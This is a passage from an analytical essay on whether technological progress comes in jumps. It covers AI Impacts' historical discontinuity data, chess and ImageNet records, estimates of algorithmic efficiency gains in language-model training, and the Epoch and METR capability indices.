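Most series in these databases are named after a product or a function, which may cover several methods. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades, yet one series contains both. The DNA sequencing series, which starts in 2001, also includes a change of method. Around 2008, sequencing centres began switching from the Sanger method, the standard since the 1970s, to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and costs then fell much faster. The random-walk model can only treat such a switch as noise, and DNA sequencing has the largest noise in the table above.

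Koh and Magee provide the best direct evidence that trends can survive changes of method. They found no jumps in capability and no clear levelling off in information or energy technologies, even when one technology displaced another on a large scale. Information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3% to 13%. Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves are only short segments of these long, noisy exponentials. They cite Christensen, who found that components levelled off at particular firms rather than across the industry, and Henderson, who found that an apparent plateau in a chip-making technique did not last.

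Progress can be very uneven from year to year even when the long-run rate is steady. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They tracked the 99th percentile of products for each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and classed a year as one of rapid improvement if the best level so far rose by more than about 26%. Of the episodes of rapid improvement, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such a year, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the gain on average, compared with a third if growth had been steady.

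Part of that concentration comes from starting each window with a year selected for its large gain. A jump in a component's specifications can also happen without a new method. The jumps were hard to predict, however. M'Hamdi and Jeong extended the analysis to 204 capabilities and gave a forecasting model extra information about the range of products on sale, competition between manufacturers and changes in the market. The expanded model predicted advances no better than one that used only the history of the frontier.

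Even a complete replacement of the leading method can look ordinary in data of this kind. The hypothetical methods A, B and C replace one another every ten years, each with a ceiling ten times the last. The log of the frontier rises by an average of 0.23 a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line relating noise to the rate of improvement, and it gives a noise of about 0.20 for a technology improving this fast. So the frontier is only slightly noisier than normal, despite its stalls and surges. Its good years also come in runs, as in the real data, though Farmer and Lafond point out that recording yearly averages can produce the same pattern.

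The databases contain even less information about methods that failed. Nagy and colleagues required ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, so a method that its developers abandoned after six years could not have its own series. The end of a series isn't evidence of failure either. Many of the chemical series end together because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. We therefore can't use these records to estimate how often promising methods fail.

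Cost is also different from capability. The Santa Fe series for television sets recorded only their price, even though the sets improved greatly. For AI, the closest equivalent would be the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test, but safety researchers also need to know what the best systems can do at any price. Koh and Magee's measures are closer to capability in that sense, but they cover physical quantities such as bits stored and energy transported. Applying the results to AI capability means assuming that test scores behave similarly.

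A predictable trend is therefore weak evidence that the method behind it stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts use only past costs, which could follow much the same path whether engineers refined one method or kept replacing it. On premise 1, the MIT records support the claim that long trends can continue through changes of method, at least for information and energy. We still don't know how many of the other trends are envelopes, because the Santa Fe series record cost and production but not the method used each year.

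## What counts as a discontinuity, and how often one occurs

The MIT records show no jumps where one technology displaced another. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for exceptions because it wanted to know how likely AI is to leap suddenly towards human-level ability. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised up to 2020) collects cases in which a technology seemed to leap ahead of its trend.

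### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

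discontinuity = (new value − last value) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

A discontinuity is "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred. It is "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. The Meidum Pyramid was a discontinuity of about a thousand years by the formula, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, did not count it as robust. The even more surprising Pyramid of Djoser had been built about forty years before, which left the expected trend unclear.

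Measuring jumps in years of progress makes discontinuities easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. If a measure has barely moved for millennia, a modest gain can equal thousands of years of progress at the past rate. A measure that doubles every year would have to rise about two-thousandfold in one year to get ten years ahead of its trend. If method B in the earlier worked example stayed secret until year 20, the frontier would suddenly jump fivefold, but that is only seven years of progress at the long-run rate, so AI Impacts would not call it substantial.

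The formula also doesn't count stalls. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero (AI Impacts, 2019). The investigation therefore can't fully test premise 1, which would also be false if measures usually stalled for years when methods changed.

### How many trends jumped

The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. In total they found 88 discontinuities, of which 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can show up in several trends:

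| Event | Measure | Approximate jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 9,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
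| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
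| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust discontinuity. That is a loose upper bound on how common they are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain one. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. A random sample of technologies would presumably have fewer jumps. The figure could also be too low, because AI Impacts studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The trends also overlap, with four of the ten events coming from three closely related series on the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

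Even in this sample, the average trend had only about one large robust jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Grace still found them more common than she had expected.

The number of discontinuities varied greatly with the kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities. Six tracked something closer to what the product is for, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, and these had two discontinuities in total, neither large. Most AI test scores are probably closer to the second group, which is some reason to expect them to be smooth, but six trends is a very small sample.

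### Jumps with and without new methods

People use "discontinuity" both for a change of method and for a jump in the measure. Either can happen without the other:

| | Jump of ten years or more | No such jump |
|---|---|---|
| **New method** | Nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors | Telecommunications, particle accelerators |
| **Same method** | Washington Monument, Paris Gun | Chess programs from 1984 to 2018 |

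Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new method causing a jump. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a different source of energy, which physicists had only recently discovered.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a less clear-cut case, because the first material of a new class only slightly beat the old class and the second made a much larger jump. Until 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists believed that theory ruled out anything above about 30 K. Then researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that worked at 35 K. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the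 maximum superconducting temperature*, this was a jump of 26 years. In 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 K, a jump of 140 years.

Progress afterwards was much faster, at 5.7 K a year by AI Impacts' estimate. Grace saw the same pattern elsewhere. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. The fast progress in superconductors did not last at ordinary pressure. The record reached about 133 K in the 1990s and stood for more than thirty years, until a team from the University of Houston and Argonne raised it to about 150 K, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

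Telecommunications changed methods more smoothly. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015, as telegraphs gave way to coaxial cables and then optical fibre. It measured performance as the amount of information a link carries each second multiplied by the distance it covers. If growth was exponential, fibre came 27 years early, but AI Impacts preferred a curve on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Its better argument does not depend on the curve. The data leave out the best coaxial cables and the worst early fibres, and with those included, fibre probably started no more than twice as good as cable, which is about six years of progress. According to a 2023 note, the page contains uncorrected errors, but they probably do not affect the conclusion.

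Particle accelerators also went through several designs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) tested three measures of performance: particle energy, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle nears the speed of light. Each fitted a single exponential, with no jump of more than ten years' progress.

Jumps without a new method tend to come from someone deciding to build something bigger. The Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built in 1884, 106 years ahead of its trend, although it is a stack of stones held up by weight and friction, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Race to the Sky* describes. In the First World War, Germany shelled Paris with the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. The gun fired shells to a height of about 42 kilometres. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but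 wasn't worth building, because it was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and carried a small payload.

Gradual improvement can also cause a jump if a technology must pass some threshold before it enters the record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and by 1909 the fastest ocean liners averaged that speed across the Atlantic. If the aeroplane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump.

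These cases show that a new method is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump, but not how often a new method brings one. Estimating that would require listing the changes of method in a fair sample of technologies and counting how many brought jumps, whereas AI Impacts started from suspected jumps.

### How much depends on the measure and the curve

Whether ship size had any jumps depends on the curve used for the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* followed the largest class of British warship from 1637 to 1876. Measured against a trend that was linear and then exponential, cargo capacity had eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress and weight had six. Measured against a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a fixed date, neither had any jumps that large. Three of the ships that counted as jumps on the first trend, the *Ville de Paris*,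 the *Hibernia* and the *Queen*, seem to have used no dramatically different technology.

The hyperbola fits the earlier data well, but it reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship built shortly before then can be many years early. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship, was 416 years early in capacity on the exponential trend but 11 years early on the hyperbola, the most the hyperbola allowed for a ship of any size at that date. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent check, used the ship's length and got about 40 years, and builders did take about four decades to make a longer ship. The hyperbola removes the jumps only by predicting infinitely large ships, so the exponential is the better guide here, though its exact figures mean little.

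The largest jumps remain large when a different curve is fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still puts the jump from nuclear weapons at more than three thousand years of progress at the previous rate if the trend was linear, or if the early data point for gunpowder is left out.

A discontinuity in one measure can be absent from another. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Producing the same explosive energy with an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development. By cost per unit of energy, nuclear weapons were no clear improvement, though the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. A chart of that measure would not have shown the most important change in 1945, that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

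Small changes in definition can have equally large effects. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest free-standing structures still standing at the time. The Washington Monument's jump disappears in the second series. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of two thousand years for a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

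### AlexNet

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI. One comes from ImageNet, an annual photo-labelling contest that began in 2010. A program could give five labels for each image, and it made an error if none of them was right. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and 25.8% in 2011. Both years' best programs used hand-designed image features. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, cut the error rate to 16.4%, while every other team still got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

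AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates a jump of three years from the raw error rate. Cutting errors from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%, so it also uses two other scales. The jump is four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. AlexNet does not count as a substantial discontinuity because all three jumps are shorter than ten years.

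This is much weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds. The "earlier trend" is a single yearly improvement of 2.4 percentage points. At that rate, a program that labelled every image correctly in 2012 would have been less than ten years early, so AlexNet could not have passed the test on the raw scale. A ten-year jump is possible on the other scales, but its size depends heavily on the 2011 result. If that year's best program had had an error rate of 26.8%, one point worse, AlexNet would have been nearly twelve years early on the reciprocal scale. AlexNet was a major change of method, but two years of earlier results are too few to show whether it broke the trend.

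### Chess before and after neural networks

Chess has a far longer record. Elo points measure players' strength, and a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64% against an opponent. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another on standard hardware and published a rating list. Its top program had 1,631 points at the end of 1984 and 3,502 at the end of 2018, an average gain of 55 points a year.

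AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in that period. The biggest was about four years, in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points. The association introduced faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Without those 120 points, the jump would have been only about two years. The top rating did not change in 1986, which may help explain why Ayres wrote the following year that progress had slowed.

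The leading chess programs of those decades searched through possible sequences of moves and judged the resulting positions with a formula that people had written by hand. Programmers constantly improved the search and the formula, but chess up to 2018 is still a fair example of steady progress without a jump or a change in the basic method.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to judge positions in their free chess program, which was already among the strongest. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the old formula combined chess concepts that experts had chosen and tuned. The network learned from the scores of millions of positions that a program had already searched to a moderate depth. Programmers had first used this kind of network in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish kept its search, so only one part of the method changed. The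 network added about 93 Elo points in 60,000 fast test games and about 89 in 40,000 slower ones. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the whole gain over the previous version at about 130 points, or less than two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate.

The change hardly shows on the Swedish list. Stockfish 12 raised the top rating by 44 points in 2020, less than in an average year. The next three years added 5, 3 and 5 points, and then the association closed the list. Some of this slowdown probably comes from the measure, because the best programs draw most of their games against one another, especially in slower games, and a program that mostly draws cannot get a much higher rating than its rivals. Draws made up 45% of Stockfish's fast test games and 61% of the slower ones. Stockfish has kept improving in its developers' own tests, with gains of up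 to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, though these points are not comparable with those on the Swedish list.

At first, users had to switch the network on. Three years later the hand-written formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, and the developers deleted it. People could read that formula and see how much each chess concept counted towards a score. They can't do this with the network that replaced it, and no one could have told from the top ratings in those years that the readable formula was gone.

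## Language-model training: a steady efficiency trend with two large steps inside it

The ImageNet and chess records show when scores rose but reveal little about each invention's contribution. For language models, researchers have tried to estimate both. In the best-known estimate, the computation needed to train a model to a given result fell steadily, halving about every eight months. When another group tried to rebuild that gain one invention at a time, most of it came from two changes, whose benefits grew as developers used more computation for training.

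### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to match an old method's result. If the old method reaches some score with 1,000 units of computation and the new one needs 250, the gain is 4. For language models, the result is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

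A single number can describe the efficiency gain only if the gain is the same at every budget. Suppose that for a harder target the old method needs 100,000 units and the new one 5,000. The gain is then 20, though neither method has changed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with a budget of *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with a budget of *C*. An invention is scale-independent if *f* is constant and scale-dependent if *f* changes with the budget.

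### The smooth estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models on three standard sets of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters (mostly weights), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is a floor that most of their fits leave out. The other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, growing by a fixed percentage each year. In the best fit, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure but count from 2012.) The computation developers actually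 used grew about a millionfold, so it contributed more than better methods did.

This trend is smooth partly by assumption, because a formula with a fixed yearly percentage cannot produce a step. Ho and colleagues tested for changes of pace by fitting separate rates before and after various years. Only a break at the start of 2017 made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, and they warned that the test had little statistical power. The data are therefore consistent with a step around the time the transformer appeared.

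A separate fit gave the transformer a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total gain on a log scale, or nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but this seems to be a 61-fold gain on one translation test, which Ho and colleagues quote from earlier work. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the original translation results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. Their upper figure comes from comparing the transformer with several older networks working together, so it includes the compute used to train all of them.

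Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. The 2024 model treats all developers in a given year as equally good, but developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates progress. If they use less data because their methods need less, the fit overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

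Whitfill's rough calculation suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The estimate is inversely proportional to the exponent *β*, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Because rates compound, applying that correction to the whole estimate would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Direct experiments on very small models have since found a gain larger than threefold, so the full correction is probably too large. Still, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 paper for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

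### Rebuilding the gain one invention at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that change only one component of a system. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range reduced the computation by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order by 1.44. Other changes produced smaller gains.

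Together the changes were worth less than these figures suggest. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the modern transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the experiment would exaggerate how much newer engines had contributed.

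Improvements do not always overlap this much. Sanderson and colleagues added three of them to an older design with about 50 million parameters and measured a joint gain of 3.48, close to the 3.65 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Some of the difference from the ablations may arise because the ablations removed parts from a modern system. In a model with 110 million parameters, the same three improvements gave a joint gain of only 1.80, although Sanderson and colleagues had classed them as helping equally at all scales. Two model sizes and short training runs are not enough to establish a trend.

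Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of the network's parameters for each token), 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000.

### Gains that grow with the budget

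Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain by training LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, in many sizes, on web text. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss to account for the part of the text that no model can predict. The remaining loss fell as a power of the training computation, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's line was steeper. A "retro" transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, so those changes hardly affected the slope.

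With different slopes, the gap between the lines widens as budgets grow. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. For a transformer with training budget *C*, setting the two losses equal gives

gain ∝ *C*<sup>(0.093/0.067) − 1</sup> ≈ *C*<sup>0.39</sup>

so a tenfold larger budget multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Extending the lines to the budgets of 2017 gives a gain of 77.

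The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into model size. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally. Their recipe is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives an efficiency gain from switching to the newer recipe of only about 1.2 times at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, but 3.7 times at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This assumes that developers followed the two recipes, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

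For 2023, the whole reconstruction comes to:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Log<sub>10</sub> of the gain | Share of the total in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logs of the gains because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this gap could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or errors in the measured slopes.

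### How one invention can look like steady progress

The training budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the budget, it also grows every year, even without further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage grows about 63% a year. At that rate, a 77-fold advantage in 2017 becomes about 1,400-fold by 2023, close to the 1,300-fold from multiplying the first two gains in the table. A developer that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger versions, with a sensible balance of model size and data, would appear to double the efficiency of its methods every 17 months.

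The reconstructed path still has a step in 2017, when the efficiency gain goes from nothing to 77-fold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, that step equals a little over four years of progress, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. The most important change of method in recent AI would therefore not count as a substantial discontinuity, even if it had arrived all at once.

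This supports premise 2, that AI's trend is an envelope over several methods, but only for the period that includes the switch from LSTMs. After 2017, most of the reconstructed gain comes from one architecture using more compute, as the rival explanation, scale, predicts. The efficiency trend since then is therefore poor evidence that new methods keep arriving at a regular pace.

If budgets stopped growing, efficiency gains would slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas for capability. The conventional formula is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training computation, so better algorithms always help. The extreme scale-dependent formula is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. With *T* at 10, capability cannot exceed 100 however good the algorithms become, but doubling *T* raises the limit to 400.

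Forethought's essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a less extreme estimate, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With growing compute budgets, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every seven months. At a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer itself.

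The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with a larger budget than the last, the efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, while the gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, stays at a factor of 2. A chart with a fixed, old baseline can therefore keep rising for years without any improvement on current methods.

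The zero depends on the assumption that the gain from mixture of experts stays at 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with the budget. One estimate is 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the other is 20 at 10<sup>20</sup>. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that many comparisons understate the gain because they don't give each design its best balance of size and data for the same computation. If these larger estimates are right, gains measured against dense transformers would also grow with the budget, and the figure in the third row of the table would be too small.

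### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics chips, and the LSTM results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach the training budgets of 2023. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation and notes that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many of the original papers on these inventions used models of similar size, and that their own transformer exponent agrees with another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106.

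They also varied the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations fixed. This moved the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, but it is so wide that the reconstruction's rough agreement with that estimate is only weak confirmation. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout the range, so their dominance is a safer conclusion than the total.

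A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, tried two LSTM layers, which did worse than one, and dropped a standard LSTM setting that hurt performance on large datasets. But they admit that the whole field has spent years tuning transformers, and that researchers long underrated one optimiser for transformers until someone found the right settings. On the other hand, their training sequences were only 128 tokens long, which could have understated the transformer's advantage because transformers may do relatively better on long texts.

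The gap in slopes applies to the old LSTM, not to every network that reads text in sequence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a redesigned LSTM with dense transformers in 672 training runs, with up to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss for the same computation throughout. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops it, and the transformers followed a 2023 design without mixture of experts. Even so, the redesigned LSTM was competitive at budgets within the range that Gundlach and colleagues could only extrapolate to.

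Records of existing models have not resolved the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated efficiency gains from models' scores on many tests, but it had too few starting models across different budgets to check whether the gains depend on scale. Across the studies Epoch AI collected, the uncertainty ranges for efficiency gains span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Better data instead of better models

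Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and several writers think better data accounts for most of the recent gain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued this early. As Epoch AI summarises the case, developers spent very large sums moving from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text. Epoch AI adds that models kept improving over a recent year in which training computation grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023, before reasoning training, which also contributed.

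Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, made of pages that a trained classifier had selected as useful from much larger web scrapes. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

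At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. These gains overlap, as in the ablations, so the measured joint improvement was about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year) rather than their product of 44-fold.

This conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' account than it first appears to. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the transformer was already in place, so their results don't cover the largest step in the table. Both studies find that refinements to the transformer since then have brought only modest savings in small models. They differ mainly over data, where Gundlach and colleagues allow for at most a threefold gain. Some of that difference probably comes from how the studies measure performance, since filtering for informative pages may help a model answer exam questions more than it helps it predict ordinary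 web text. The choice of test clearly matters. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020s collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal documents, did worse on these tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText.

The gains from data might also shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text was the worst choice with little computation, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. They predict that for a full 240-trillion-token web archive, this reversal could come at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Forethought puts the largest training runs at around 10<sup>26</sup>, so filtering should remain useful for some time. Still, a gain of 12 in a small model may be much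 smaller in a large one.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making very large training runs possible by preventing failures such as unstable weights and exhausted memory. A change that keeps a huge run from collapsing can have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 in a small model that would have trained successfully without it. Gains from better data are limited for a different reason. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive only up to a point.

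## Reasoning models: one index, two trend lines

Reasoning training was the next large change of method after those that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and within six months DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own. Epoch AI and METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, have since each scored models from before and after this change on a common scale. Progress sped up in 2024 on both scales. How much of the speed-up was due to reasoning models, and how meaningful its size is, depends partly on how the scales work.

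### How the two indices work

The best models soon get almost everything right on any one test, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one longer scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In the original fit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.81 and a slope of 1, they would score 50% and 70%. With a slope of 4, GPT-5 would score 97%, so the same gap in capability produces a much larger gap in scores on a steeper test.

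The fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can have taken different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number also does not show differences between kinds of ability. Several Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images.

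METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

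The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>)

In this formula, *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is the AI's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 0.69, each doubling of task length would halve the odds of success. An AI with a two-hour horizon would then succeed 67% of the time on one-hour tasks and 33% of the time on four-hour tasks.

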